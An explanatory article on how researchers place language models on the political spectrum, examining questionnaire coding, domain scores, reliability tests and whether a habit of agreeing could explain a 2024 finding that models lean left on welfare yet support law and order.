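# Left on welfare, firm on crime: how language models' political stances differ between policy domains

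## How political positions are measured and averaged

Many large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will take a side when a user asks them to answer a political question. Researchers use these answers to place models on the political spectrum, mostly with existing questionnaires written for human voters. The result is often an aggregate placement, a single position on the left-right scale computed from answers on every subject in the questionnaire.

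*Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) uses statements drawn from European voter questionnaires. Suppose a model agrees with two of them, one calling for an hourly minimum wage and the other for allowing facial recognition software in the video surveillance of public places. The left usually demands a minimum wage, while support for wider surveillance tends to come from the right. If each answer counts equally, the model lands in the centre of a left-right scale. A model that rejects both statements lands there too, as does one that answers "neutral" to both, even though the three models give different answers to each statement.

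A model's stance, here, is only the direction in which it answers, for or against. The word implies nothing about inner belief.

### Deciding what counts as left

The left-right scale runs from progressive positions on the left, through compromise positions, to conservative ones on the right. Political scientists dispute its validity, but Ceron and colleagues note that other researchers have validated it across many countries, and it remains the usual measure. To apply it to a questionnaire, someone has to decide which answers count as left and which as right.

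One way is to code the statements. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) took 89 political statements, and two of the authors marked whether agreeing with each one is left-wing or right-wing and whether its subject is economic or cultural. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77 on the first judgement and 0.76 on the second, where 1 would be perfect. That is good, but it means informed readers sometimes disagree about which answer is left-wing. Coders must also keep track of direction, because disagreement with a left-wing proposal implies a right-wing position, as Otjes and Louwerse (2014) point out in *Spatial Models in Voting Advice Applications*.

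The alternative is to code the parties instead of the statements. Ceron and colleagues used the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which specialists place European parties on a scale from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right). They counted parties below 4 as left, those from 4 to 6 as centre and the rest as right, then checked which parties' answers each model matched. With this method, researchers don't have to classify each statement as left or right. But a party's score is itself a summary of all its policies, so a party that combines generous welfare with harsh sentencing also gets a single number.

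### The questionnaires

The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, has an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from authoritarian to libertarian. Two axes describe the model above better, since its answers on the minimum wage affect the economic score and its answers on surveillance affect the social one. The model comes out as left-wing and somewhat authoritarian. But each axis is still an average. A model that is strict on crime and permissive on religion or family life would score in the middle of the social axis, even though its views on these topics are not moderate.

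Faulborn and colleagues object that the test's makers have published little about how they developed or pretested the propositions, that some propositions are loaded, and that one concerns astrology. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), the economic axis has only 18 questions, which makes its score vary more between runs.

Voting advice applications are a better documented source. These online questionnaires match a voter's answers on policy statements with those of parties or candidates. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which the Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes before major elections, had 38 statements in 2025 and drew more than nine million users on its first day. For the 2023 Swiss election, Smartvote offered 75 questions; 84 per cent of candidates took part, and the site produced about 1.8 million voting recommendations. These questionnaires appeal to researchers because politicians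 have answered the same questions, so a model's answers can be compared with theirs.

Many of these applications also reduce their results to two axes. *Calculating the nearest political party*, from euandi2019, uses an economic axis and a cultural axis, each running from 0 to 100. Every party starts at a neutral 50 on both axes, and its answers move it from there.

### From answers to one position

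Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, show the matching method at its plainest. They put the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements to seven open models in German and English and coded "yes" as 0, "neutral" as 1 and "no" as 2. For each party they then computed

match = average over all statements of (1 − |party's answer − model's answer| / 2).

A model's answer scores 1 if it is the same as a party's, 0 if it is the opposite, and a half if one is "neutral" and the other is "yes" or "no". In English, Meta's Llama 3 70B had a 79 per cent match with the left-wing party Die Linke and a 25 per cent match with the far-right AfD.

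Exler and colleagues combined five such matches into one position by converting them into a hypothetical distribution of parliamentary seats. They gave the parties values from −1 to 1 in the order in which they sit in the Bundestag and took the average, weighted by seats. If seats are proportional to the matches, Llama 3 70B scores about −0.25, which is moderately left. The values are somewhat arbitrary, since the Greens count as 0 because they sit in the middle, although Exler and colleagues describe the party as centre-left. The statements on facial recognition at railway stations, on turning back asylum seekers at the border and on a 15-euro minimum wage each count once in the sum, and readers cannot tell from the final figure which of them moved it.

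Faulborn and colleagues average answers without reference to political parties. For each set of statements, left-coded and right-coded, they subtract the share of answers that disagree from the share that agree. They then subtract the left result from the right one and halve the difference, which gives a score from −1 (entirely left) to 1 (entirely right). A score of zero can come from a model that answers neutrally throughout or from one that gives firm left-wing answers on half the subjects and firm right-wing answers on the other half. They also score economic and cultural statements separately, but these scores reveal such a split only when it falls between those two groups.

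The remaining method takes its axis from human answers. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) used the answers of 184 elected members of the Swiss National Council to 67 Smartvote questions, representing each politician as a list of 67 numbers. Principal component analysis finds the weighting of the questions that spreads the politicians out as far as possible along one line. A question gets a large weight if it divides parliament along its main split and a very small one if almost everyone agrees on it. A second line, at right angles to the first, captures as much of the remaining spread as possible. The two lines together accounted for 66.8 per cent of the variation in Barmettler's data, and the first closely followed the familiar left-to-right order of the parties.

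Only afterwards did Barmettler add the models. A model's position on a line is

position = sum over all questions of weight × (model's answer − politicians' average answer),

with the weights and averages fixed by the politicians alone. This is a sensible way to compare models with people, but it assumes that the combinations found in parliament are the ones that matter. If members who want a minimum wage mostly distrust surveillance, a model that supports both gets pushed in opposite directions along the main line and ends near the middle. What is unusual about the model, namely the combination, drops out.

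People also choose the name of each axis. Smartvote draws its political map with correspondence analysis, a related technique for categorical answers. In its *Description de la méthode* (2026), Smartvote acknowledges that it chooses the labels "left-right" and "conservative-liberal" subjectively, after the calculation, and that the content of the axes can change between elections.

The axes also depend on whose answers are analysed. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and analysed the models' own assessments. The main axis, which accounted for 54.7 per cent of the variation, ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, and the next separated China-critical positions from support for a multipolar, free-market order. Such an axis shows how models differ from one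 another, but its centre is the average model, so it cannot show whether models as a group are to the left of voters.

### Smartvote's eight axes

A domain profile lists a model's stance in each policy domain separately. Smartvote plots politicians' profiles on a spider chart with eight axes. Ceron and colleagues applied these categories to 239 statements from seven countries, and 193 of the statements fitted at least one category. The topics below come from Smartvote's *Methodenbeschreibung* (2026). The last column gives the usual coding, which is not part of the chart.

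| Axis | Typical topics | Support usually counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Open foreign policy | EU relations, development aid, free trade | left |
| Liberal economic policy | privatisation, deregulation, subsidies | right |
| Restrictive financial policy | spending cuts, tax cuts | right |
| Law and order | police, army, intelligence services, criminal penalties | right |
| Restrictive migration policy | immigration limits, asylum, naturalisation | right |
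| Expanded environmental protection | renewable energy, transport, wildlife | left |
| Expanded welfare state | social benefits and insurance | left |
| Liberal society | personal lifestyle, privacy, religion | left |

Each axis runs from 0 to 100, where 100 means full support for the goal in its name. A "yes" earns 100 points, "rather yes" 75, "rather no" 25 and "no" 0, and Smartvote reverses the points for questions where "no" supports the goal. If an axis has six questions, the maximum is 600 points, so a candidate with 450 points scores 75. Since the questions change with every election, Smartvote warns against comparing charts from different years.

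Smartvote's *Fragebogen für die National- und Ständeratswahlen 2023* has a typical question for each of the three domains discussed most below. The security question is whether Switzerland should ban automatic facial recognition in public spaces. The migration question is about easier requirements for naturalisation, and the economic question is about a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month for full-time work. All three need reverse scoring, because a "yes" goes against law and order, restrictive migration policy and liberal economic policy respectively.

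The facial recognition question counts on two axes. A "yes" lowers the score for law and order and raises the one for liberal society, which includes privacy. The minimum wage statement also counts twice in the coding by Ceron and colleagues, where agreement supports the welfare state and disagreement supports a liberal economy. In the Swiss questionnaire, a question on leaving the Schengen agreement and restoring border checks counts on three axes, and one on lowering the voting age to 16 counts on none. Support for a free-trade agreement with the United States counts toward both an open foreign policy and a liberal economy, so one "yes" adds to a goal usually coded as left and to another usually coded as right.

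The eight scores are therefore not independent. Some of the contrast between a low score on law and order and a high one on liberal society comes from how the scores are calculated. The chart still shows differences between policy areas that a single scale would hide. SwissCommunity's *Online guidance for voters ahead of the federal elections* describes a typical right-wing candidate as keen on deregulation, law and order and tighter immigration rules, with no interest in a larger welfare state or environmental causes. If a model shared half of that profile and rejected the other half, the chart would show it.

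### Which models can answer

Some language models don't give usable answers to questionnaires. Developers first train a base model to predict text, much of it from the web. Given a political statement, a base model may just continue the text in a similar way. Developers then train it on example answers and on human preferences between answers, which produces an instruction-tuned model that works as an assistant. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) could follow these stages in OLMo 3 because its makers have released the training data and intermediate versions of the model. In the earlier study, Ceron and colleagues got no reliable answers from base models, so most of the evidence on political stances concerns instruction-tuned models.

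### Reliability and two kinds of consistency

A model's stance is reliable if it stays the same when only the wording, the answer order or the random sampling changes. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues in three paraphrases each. Every model answered yes to every version of the question on equal rights for women. When asked which side is justified in the Kashmir dispute, OpenAI's GPT-5 mostly favoured India, but at least one paraphrase produced the opposite answer. GPT-5 gave opposite answers on no other issue. The study cannot fully separate the effect of wording from chance, because each model answered each version only once, at a setting that allows random variation.

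Within-domain consistency means taking the same side on different questions in one policy domain. A model is inconsistent in this sense if its answers support facial recognition in public places but also support limiting the secret services' power to track people online, even if it gives both answers reliably.

Cross-domain consistency means taking the same political side, left or right, in different domains. The model in the example about the minimum wage and surveillance cameras lacks it. That model could still be perfectly reliable, and it could also be fully consistent within each domain if it gave the left-wing answer to every economic question and the right-wing answer to every security question.

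Ceron and colleagues say a model has a "worldview" only if it is both reliable and consistent. But they count a model as consistent if it keeps either a steady stance within policy issues or a steady leaning across them, which are quite different properties. Reliability has to come first, since a stance that changes with the phrasing can't be meaningfully compared with others.

Since 2023 most studies have placed models left of centre, using several of the methods described above. All seven models that Exler and colleagues tested were on the left of the Bundestag's seating order, and the 66 that Barmettler tested with Smartvote clustered to the left of the average Swiss parliamentarian. *Navigating the digital spectrum* usually places larger models in the left-libertarian quadrant of a two-axis test. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026)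 uses predicted votes on real parliamentary motions and reports left-leaning or centrist tendencies in leading models. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues describe the leanings of small open models as more mixed.

These placements broadly agree on the direction of the average, but that average could reflect either a mild lean to the left on everything or strong left-wing stances in some domains partly offset by right-wing ones in others. As an example of the second pattern, Ceron and colleagues found that larger models favoured both the welfare state and law and order.

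## The 2024 study that found left-leaning models favouring law and order

Ceron and colleagues, five researchers at universities in Stuttgart, Zagreb and Manchester, found the contrast between welfare and policing in a study first posted in February 2024 and published in final form that November. Others had already reported that ChatGPT and similar models leaned left. Ceron and colleagues questioned this, since a model might give a left-wing answer only because of the question's wording, and even a stable left-wing average could hide different leanings on different subjects.

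Ceron and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models. Three were versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The others were Mistral 7B, Google's Flan-T5 XXL with 11 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which they list at 20 billion. All six date from 2022 or 2023, so the results describe an early generation of chatbots, far behind current models. The finding that "larger models" favoured law and order rests on only three models, GPT-3.5 and the two bigger versions of Llama 2.

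Without reliable answers from base models, the researchers could not tell whether the stances come from the original training text or from later training. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues studied that question in their later work.

### The statements and their coding

The 239 statements come from voting advice applications for elections held between 2021 and 2023. Sixty are from Switzerland, 38 from Germany, 37 from Hungary, 30 each from Italy and the Netherlands, 24 from Spain and 20 from Poland. They include proposals to raise taxes on air traffic, pay Dutch primary school teachers as much as secondary school teachers, and let Hungarians vote at 16.

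Most of these are concrete proposals, unlike many propositions in the Political Compass Test. In her doctoral thesis, *Methods for Mining Political Opinions from Texts and Large Language Models*, Ceron (2025) gives another reason to prefer them. Developers train chatbots to be careful with highly ideological questions, such as those about gender or race, but a question about an air traffic tax may not trigger the same safeguards.

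Three annotators with a background in political science sorted the statements into Smartvote's eight domains. For each domain, they decided by majority vote whether agreeing with a statement supports the policy, opposes it or has no bearing on it. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was highest for migration (0.88) and lowest for law and order (0.58), the domain that produced the study's most surprising result. Law and order is also one of the smallest domains, with 19 statements, compared with 55 on the liberal economy.

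### Testing whether an answer is reliable

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Ceron and colleagues put each prompt to a model 30 times, discarded unclear replies and calculated the share of the rest that supported the statement. They used a bootstrap to estimate how far chance could have shifted that share. They drew a new set of answers at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the share, repeating this 1,000 times. The confidence interval is the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of those shares.

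An answer passes the test only if both 0.45 and 0.55 lie outside this interval. If a model agrees 24 times out of 30, the interval runs from roughly 0.65 to 0.93 and the answer passes. If it agrees 20 times, the interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.83, which includes 0.55, so the answer fails even though the model agreed two-thirds of the time.

The next three tests change the statement:

- **Paraphrase.** ChatGPT wrote three paraphrases of each statement, and native speakers checked a sample of 60. A model has to take the same stance on all three as on the original.
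- **Negation.** Native speakers added a "not" or its equivalent. A model that supports the original has to reject the negated version, and the other way round.
- **Semantic opposite.** Native speakers reversed the meaning without using a "not", preferably by changing only the main verb. "Facial recognition should be allowed" could become "facial recognition should be banned". Again the model has to switch sides.

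The fifth test reverses the order of the answer options, so "agree or disagree" becomes "disagree or agree". Some models favour an option because of its place in the list, so their answers change when the order does.

Each statement had six versions (the original, three paraphrases, a negation and an opposite), which made 1,434 in total. Ceron and colleagues tested every version with six prompt templates, the instructions that surround the statement, and with the answer options in two orders, which made 17,208 prompts. With 30 answers to each prompt, they collected more than half a million answers per model.

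For most models, the study used three templates with a personal question, such as whether the model agrees, and three with an impersonal classification task. GPT-3.5 responded less well to the personal templates, so the study used two of those and four impersonal ones for that model. The type of template made no significant difference to reliability.

All of the templates asked about the long-term impact on society, and only one of the six in the standard set used "agree" and "disagree". The other five asked whether the statement was "beneficial" or "harmful", or "favorable" or "detrimental", so many of the recorded stances are judgements about whether a policy benefits society. A person might think that wider video surveillance would reduce crime and benefit society, and still oppose it on privacy grounds. The templates also told the model to give no reasons and offered no neutral option,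 which Ceron and colleagues acknowledge may have hidden more nuanced views.

### How the models compared with people

To find out how consistent people are on the same tests, Ceron and colleagues gave six students 50 of the statements, each with one paraphrase, a negation and an opposite. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative if the answers tend to be opposite. A perfectly consistent respondent would score 1 on paraphrases and −1 on negations and opposites, where the answer should change sides every time.

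The last two columns of the table compare the six templates, using the original wording of all 239 statements. The first of them gives Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. The final column gives the share of statements on which a model took the same stance under every template.

| Respondent | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite | Agreement across templates | Same stance in all templates |
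|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 | 0.61 | 57.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | −0.17 | 0.39 | 35.9% |
| Flan-T5 XXL 11B | 0.66 | −0.27 | −0.33 | 0.58 | 66.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.63 | −0.36 | −0.23 | 0.58 | 51.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 | 0.78 | 82.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 | 0.78 | 74.8% |
| Six students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 | – | – |

Llama 2 70B was as consistent as the students on paraphrases, but the best models reached only −0.36 on negations, about half the students' −0.69. The two smallest models did no better than a random baseline on negations and opposites. A model that supports both having a minimum wage and not having one has no usable stance on the issue, even if it gives the same answers every time.

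The students were not perfectly consistent either, which suggests that negated policy statements are hard for anyone. The students are also only a rough benchmark, because there were just six of them and they answered in English, which was the first language of only one. But the gap between the students and the models is too wide for these limitations to explain.

Larger models were generally more reliable. Ceron estimated that about half of the statements passed all five tests for the large models, and only about a tenth for the small ones. The political analysis used only the statements that passed. As intended, removing the unreliable answers made stances vary less from template to template for every model except GPT-3.5. However, the political profile of even a large model therefore covers only about half of the questionnaire, and the excluded statements may well be the more divisive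 ones.

### Matching the models with parties

Ceron and colleagues first compared the models' reliable answers with those of left, centre and right parties. Experts had answered on behalf of the Hungarian parties. In Switzerland, where individual candidates fill in the questionnaire, the majority answer among a party's candidates counted as the party's. Reducing all party answers to "agree", "disagree" and "neutral" hardly changed the distances between parties, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the full and simplified versions.

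A more serious problem is that some parties agree with more of the statements than others do. Ceron and colleagues simulated one model that agrees with every statement and another that rejects every statement. The agreeing model matched left and centre parties better, and the disagreeing model matched right-wing parties better. A real model that tends to agree with statements regardless of their content would therefore look left-wing.

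They dealt with this by analysing agreements and disagreements separately. Even among disagreements, where right-wing parties have the advantage, all six models matched left parties best. Llama 2 70B had the widest gap, matching left parties at 10 per cent, centre parties at 5.09 per cent and right-wing parties at 2.54 per cent. These figures are presumably low because reliable disagreements make up a small part of each questionnaire. Llama 2 70B was also the closest to the left among agreements, and Llama 2 7B was the furthest from it.

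This is decent evidence that the overall lean is more than a by-product of the models' tendency to agree. Still, Ceron and colleagues think one can reliably claim a left-wing lean only for models with at least 20 billion parameters, which in their sample are GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B.

### Scoring a policy domain

For each domain they then calculated a stance between −1 and 1, where positive values mean that the model supports the policy and negative values that it opposes it:

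stance = #agree / #annotated agree − #disagree / #annotated disagree

The denominators are the numbers of statements that the annotators coded as supporting the policy and as opposing it, which are 14 and 5 for law and order. The groups differ in size in most domains, so dividing each part by its own total stops the larger group from dominating the score. "#agree" is the number of supporting statements that the model reliably agrees with.

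It is less clear whether "#disagree" counts the opposing statements that the model agrees with or those it rejects. Ceron and colleagues write only that the formula uses the model's agreeing and disagreeing answers "that match the annotations", which, taken literally, suggests that "#disagree" counts rejections.

The way "#disagree" is counted can reverse a result. Suppose a model agrees with 7 of the 14 statements that support law and order and with 1 of the 5 that oppose it, rejecting the other 4. If "#disagree" counts agreement with opposing statements, the stance is 7/14 − 1/5 = 0.3, or mild support. If it counts rejections of those statements, the stance is 7/14 − 4/5 = −0.3, and the same answers look like opposition.

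The formula produces the scale Ceron and colleagues describe only if the subtracted term counts agreement with opposing statements. A model that takes the law-and-order side on all 19 statements then scores 1 − 0 = 1. If the term counted rejections instead, that model would score 1 − 1 = 0, and a model would get the top score by agreeing with everything, including proposals to weaken the police.

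However, one remark in the study doesn't fit this interpretation. Ceron and colleagues attribute Llama 2 7B's neutral and negative scores on welfare, the environment and liberal society to its tendency to disagree. Yet a model that disagreed with every statement would score 0 under the sensible version of the formula, and −1 only if the formula counted rejections. Ceron's thesis describes the calculation as the proportion of agrees minus the proportion of disagrees, which doesn't settle which version was used. The code and the models' answers are public, so anyone can recalculate the scores both ways. The results below assume that a positive score means support for the policy, as Ceron and colleagues intend, but this assumption deserves checking before anyone relies on the size of a score.

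The formula's denominators also include all coded statements, even those for which the model gave no reliable answer. If half of the statements fail the tests, a model cannot score much above 0.5 even if it supports the policy every time. A moderate score can therefore mean either lukewarm support or firm support on the few statements that passed, and a score of zero may reflect balanced answers or a lack of reliable ones. To separate these cases, Ceron and colleagues flagged every domain in which a model had fewer than six reliable statements on average across the templates.

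### Results by domain

The two small models had fewer than six reliable statements in most domains, and neither took a clear stance on anything, so their match with left-wing parties did not reflect a recognisable programme. The table covers the other four models. Its entries are in words because Ceron and colleagues presented the scores as plots and verbal descriptions.

| Domain | Coded statements | Flan-T5 XXL 11B | Llama 2 13B | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
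|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded welfare state | 38 | strong support | strong support | strong support | strong support |
| Liberal society | 44 | strong support | strong support | strong support | strong support |
| Expanded environmental protection | 32 | clear support | moderate support | clear support | moderate support |
| Law and order | 19 | too few reliable answers | support | support | support |
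| Liberal economic policy | 55 | moderate support | moderate support | moderate support | moderate support |
| Restrictive financial policy | 29 | moderate support | moderate support | moderate support | moderate support |
| Open foreign policy | 25 | support | no clear stance | no clear stance | no clear stance |
| Restrictive migration policy | 16 | too few reliable answers | no clear stance | no clear stance | no clear stance |

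All four models take left-wing positions on welfare, liberal society and the environment. Ceron and colleagues point out that left-wing parties tend to be vocal on these subjects, so a good match with those parties is to be expected. The questionnaires add to the effect because these three domains account for 114 codings, against 19 for law and order. A model that was equally firm on all four domains would still come out well to the left in the party comparison.

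Ceron and colleagues call the support for law and order surprising. It appeared in all three models that gave enough reliable answers, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to one model. But a model needed reliable answers to only six statements to qualify, and the coders often disagreed about which statements belonged in the domain. The study also does not break down the results by statement, so readers cannot tell whether the models favoured surveillance, harsher sentences, more money for the police or some mixture of these. "Support for law and order" therefore describes the scores fairly, but it may be too broad a description of the answers behind them.

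On migration, the three models had enough reliable answers but took no clear side. The likely explanation is that they supported some restrictive proposals and some permissive ones. Unclear coding can't be the reason, because the annotators agreed more closely on migration than on any other domain. The foreign policy results are harder to interpret, because nearly all models' stances varied more between prompt templates than in other domains. Part of the apparent neutrality could therefore come from the prompts. Only Flan-T5 supported an open foreign policy.

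The models' right-wing positions extended beyond law and order to economics. All four moderately supported a liberal economy and a restrictive financial policy, which both usually count as right-wing. These positions are compatible with the models' support for an expanded welfare state, since a government can deregulate markets and still pay generous benefits.

The published abstract leaves this out. It says that the models support welfare, environmental protection, a liberal society and law and order, and that they have no consistent preference on foreign policy and migration, but it doesn't put the economy in either group.

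### Political bias and political worldview

Ceron and colleagues distinguish between a political bias and a political worldview. A model has a political bias if it reliably prefers a particular policy, such as a legal maximum on working hours with compulsory overtime pay. They treat this bias as a failure of representation, because a model that always takes one side reflects the opinions of part of the population and neglects the rest. They reject a common definition of bias in language technology, deviation from a correct or expected value, because political questions have no agreed correct answer. Their standard is demanding, since even a reliable preference for a very popular policy counts as bias.

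A worldview also requires consistency, either within one issue or across issues. Ceron's example of consistency within one issue is someone who supports labour groups and also wants fair wages, good working conditions and decent pensions.

The larger models met the narrower condition on welfare, the environment and liberal society. They failed the broader one because they also supported law and order and, more weakly, a liberal economy. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the models have political biases but no worldview that leans consistently one way across policy issues.

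Whether the models have a worldview depends on which version of the study is used. In an earlier version, Ceron and colleagues required both a consistent stance within domains and a consistent left or right leaning across them, and none of the six models would qualify. In the published version, they required only one of the two, so a model can have a worldview about welfare without having one about politics in general. Ceron's thesis accordingly states that language models hold consistent worldviews on some issues.

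The advice to readers also changed. The published study urges "caution in assigning a leaning to LLMs" because the leaning does not hold across policy issues. The earlier version warned against the word "worldview" because it implies an ability to hold largely consistent beliefs and reason over them. The domain scores directly support the warning about leanings but have little bearing on whether a model can reason over beliefs, since the models were prompted to give a one-word verdict without justification.

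## Could a habit of agreeing produce the pattern?

Ceron and colleagues asked models to accept or reject statements. In surveys of people that use this format, some respondents tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, a habit known as acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of around 10 per cent for the size of the effect in humans.

A habit of agreeing has little effect on the results if agreeing supports a policy in half of the statements and opposes it in the other half, because the extra agreement cancels out. The voter questionnaires used in the 2024 study don't have this balance in most policy domains.

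### A model that agrees with everything

Imagine a model that has no political leanings and agrees with every statement. A plain average would give it this score in each domain:

score = (statements where agreeing supports the policy − statements where disagreeing does) / all coded statements

For welfare, the score is (29 − 9) / 38 = +0.53. The counts in the table come from Ceron and colleagues, but the scores are new calculations based on them. The last column repeats the published stances of the two largest models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B.

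| Domain | Agreeing supports the policy | Disagreeing supports the policy | Score for always agreeing | Two largest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded welfare state | 29 | 9 | +0.53 | strong support |
| Liberal society | 31 | 13 | +0.41 | strong support |
| Expanded environmental protection | 24 | 8 | +0.50 | clear or moderate support |
| Law and order | 14 | 5 | +0.47 | support |
| Restrictive migration policy | 8 | 8 | 0 | no clear stance |
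| Open foreign policy | 11 | 14 | −0.12 | no clear stance |
| Restrictive financial policy | 10 | 19 | −0.31 | moderate support |
| Liberal economic policy | 21 | 34 | −0.24 | moderate support |

The imaginary model looks left-wing on welfare and the environment, right-wing on crime and undecided on migration. This is very close to the 2024 study's notable pattern, and it comes entirely from how the questionnaires phrase their proposals. Most of the law-and-order statements propose tougher measures, while the migration statements are evenly split.

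A model that always agreed would also look left-wing overall, because agreeing is the left-wing answer in 161 of the 258 codings (62 per cent) under the usual left-right coding of the eight domains. That helps explain why the always-agreeing model that Ceron and colleagues simulated matched left and centre parties better than right-wing ones.

The resemblance doesn't extend to economics. A model that always agreed would appear to oppose both a liberal economy and a restrictive financial policy, but the real models moderately supported both. So a habit of agreeing can't by itself explain the whole published profile, though it could still have raised some of the scores, including the one for law and order.

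### What the 2024 study does about it

To guard against a habit of agreeing, Ceron and colleagues dropped every statement on which a model failed to change sides when the statement was negated or turned into its opposite. A model that always agrees would agree both that there should be a minimum wage and that there shouldn't, so every statement would be dropped and it would have no profile.

They also scored the two kinds of statement separately. If their formula subtracts agreement with opposing statements, a model that agrees with every statement scores 14/14 − 5/5 = 0 on law and order, and 0 in every other domain.

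If the score subtracts rejections instead, which the paper's ambiguous description also allows, the same model gets 1 in all eight domains. Any remaining habit of agreeing would then raise every score. The larger models had positive scores in six of the eight domains, but real preferences could also produce that result.

The earlier version of the study offers a partial check because it used a simpler formula. It subtracted disagreements from agreements and divided by the number of reliable statements, without balancing the two kinds. With that formula, the larger models supported law and order but took no stance on migration, public finances or the economy. In the published version, they moderately supported a liberal economy and a restrictive financial policy.

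One would expect this change if some yes-saying had got through the filter. It would have lowered the two economic scores in the earlier version, and balancing would have removed that effect. By the same reasoning, balancing should also have lowered the law and order score, but support for law and order remained. That is mildly reassuring, but only if the published formula works as intended. If the formula counts rejections, it would have raised the economic scores and kept the law and order score positive even for a model that merely tends to agree.

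### What can survive the filter

Even among the reliable statements, every model except Llama 2 7B agreed more often than it disagreed. This doesn't prove that the models had a habit of agreeing. Agreeing is the left-wing answer in 62 per cent of the codings, so a model that always gave the left-wing answer would also agree more often than not.

Still, a model that tends to agree will pass the filter more often as a supporter than as an opponent. To pass as a supporter, a model must agree with four versions of a proposal (the original and three paraphrases) and reject two (the negation and the opposite). To pass as an opponent, it must reject the first four and agree with the other two.

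Suppose a model has a real position on every statement. It gives the answer that fits its position 90 per cent of the time when the fitting answer is "agree", but only 70 per cent of the time when it is "disagree". If its answers to the six versions are independent, it passes on 0.9⁴ × 0.7² = 32 per cent of the proposals it supports and on 0.7⁴ × 0.9² = 19 per cent of those it opposes. Under the simpler formula, the model would score about +0.12 on law and order even if it were evenly split on the subject. The balanced formula brings the average score back to zero, again provided that it counts agreement with opposing statements.

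Another difficulty is that only five statements oppose law and order, and for a given model, it may be that none of them passes the tests. If that model reliably agrees with four tough proposals and reliably rejects four others, its score is 4/14 − 0/5 = +0.29. It has enough reliable answers to count, and it appears to support law and order even though it rejected as many tough proposals as it accepted. In principle this can happen in any domain, but it is much less likely for the liberal economy, which has 34 opposing statements.

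### The later design

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues reused the statements to study the OLMo models, but they changed the method. They kept every statement and put all six versions to the models with 12 prompts and 30 answers to each, which makes 2,160 answers per statement. A model's stance on a statement is

S = (A − D) / (A + D),

where A is the number of "agree" answers and D the number of "disagree" answers. They then averaged the stances within each domain, giving more weight to the stronger ones. They did not balance the two kinds of statement separately.

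The effect of agreeing with everything depends on how the negations and opposites were scored. If the scoring reverses their sign, so that agreeing with "there should be no minimum wage" counts against the minimum wage, a model that always agrees is counted as in favour on four versions of each statement and against on two. Its stance on every statement is then (4 − 2) / 6, or one third. Its domain scores shrink to a third of the plain averages, which gives +0.18 on welfare, +0.16 on law and order and zero on migration. Without the reversal, the model gets the full +0.47 on law and order.

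Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues never state that they flipped the sign, but two of their remarks suggest that they did. They describe a stance close to 1 or −1 as very consistent, and contrast the base models, which never reached either value, with the later model versions. Without flipping, a model that consistently supported a proposal would agree with four versions of it and reject two, so it could reach only one third. A model could reach 1 only by agreeing with all six versions, and so contradicting itself every time.

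A smaller bias would remain even with the flip, because the weighting favours stances that agree with the original statement. A model that takes the law-and-order side on half of the statements of each kind, but agrees automatically in three answers out of ten, would have a stance of +0.8 on proposals it supports and −0.6 on those it opposes. Its law-and-order score would be about +0.09 when it should be zero. A bias of that size matters little for a strong stance, but a weak positive score on law and order needs more caution.

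### Direct tests of yes-saying

These calculations show what yes-saying could do, but not whether models are prone to it. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, which included GPT-3.5 and the three Llama 2 chat models that appear in the 2024 study. They reworded neutral questions to invite agreement. One reworded question began with "Wouldn't you agree" and suggested that the coronavirus outbreak had left Americans more united. According to Braun, the wording changed the models' answers, but in no consistent direction. Braun also objects that "yes" is an ambiguous answer to a question that begins with "wouldn't you".

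His own test is larger and uses newer models: three open models from Meta and Google, one from Mistral, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. He gave them classification tasks on legal documents in English, German and Polish. In the neutral wording, the model chose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void" for a contract clause. In other wordings, he asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed.

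In English, all five models rejected the suggested label more often when Braun replaced the neutral choice with a yes/no question. The increases ranged from 31 to 203 per cent. GPT-4o rejected the label 2,145 times out of 3,394, up from 1,265. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

A tendency to reject whatever label the question suggests explains Braun's English results better than his own conclusion, which is that the models favour the word "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. When he asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it disagreed with a label, it answered "no" 1,390 times. He reports this as a rise of 190 per cent, comparing it with the 479 times the model had chosen the second label under the neutral wording. But answering "no" to this question means accepting the first label, which the model had chosen 2,915 times under the neutral wording. Compared with that figure,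 "no" answers fell by more than half, and they fell for the other four models too.

Either way, the results count against the idea that language models naturally tend to agree. How far they apply to politics is uncertain, because legal tasks have correct answers and some of the additional rejections were correct. Braun also used only one prompt for each wording.

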